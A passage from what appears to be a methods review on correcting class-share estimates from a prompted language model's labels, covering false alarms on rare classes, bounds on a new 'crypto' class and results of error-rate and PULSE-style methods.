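Reusing them requires several assumptions. The prompt must stay the same, because examples alone can change a model's answers, as the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues shows. A system that retrieves examples for each message must also keep its retrieval method and store of examples fixed. The new class must not change either. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses one language model to compare two others, and makes a similar assumption that the judging model is equally accurate on both models' answers.

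False alarms distort the estimated share of a new class most when that class is rare. If only 1% of messages are about crypto, and a model catches 90% of them but also labels 5% of the other messages as crypto, the estimated share will be nearly 6%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (2025) found the same pattern in medicine, where small losses of specificity distorted results more at 10% disease prevalence than at 30%.

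If the 2% rate is similar for both known classes, the bank can measure it without labelled crypto messages. It can't measure the 60% without them, but it can still set a lower limit on the share of crypto messages, since the model can't catch more than 100% of them. Replacing 0.60 with 1 in the formula gives a share of at least 18%.

Attempts to estimate the shares of all classes at once have had mixed results. The 2023 calibration study tried the error-rate method and the iterative method of Saerens and colleagues, using texts the model had generated. The estimates were so unstable that accuracy often fell below that of the uncorrected model, especially with many classes. Shin and colleagues used ten real labelled examples per class to estimate the shares by the error-rate method, then applied their own correction. Accuracy rose on all four text datasets, which had only two or three classes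 each, but fell on 13 of the 17 image datasets. It dropped from 47.1% to 25.6% on SUN397.

All of these methods need labelled examples of every class or, for the generated texts, a model that can write them. PULSE and its successors need no labelled examples of the new class, but nobody appears to have published a test of them on a prompted language model's outputs. PULSE would need labelled messages from the known classes beyond those used as prompt examples. It would also have very few thresholds to choose from if the model returned only a label or assigned a score of 0.99 to nearly every message.
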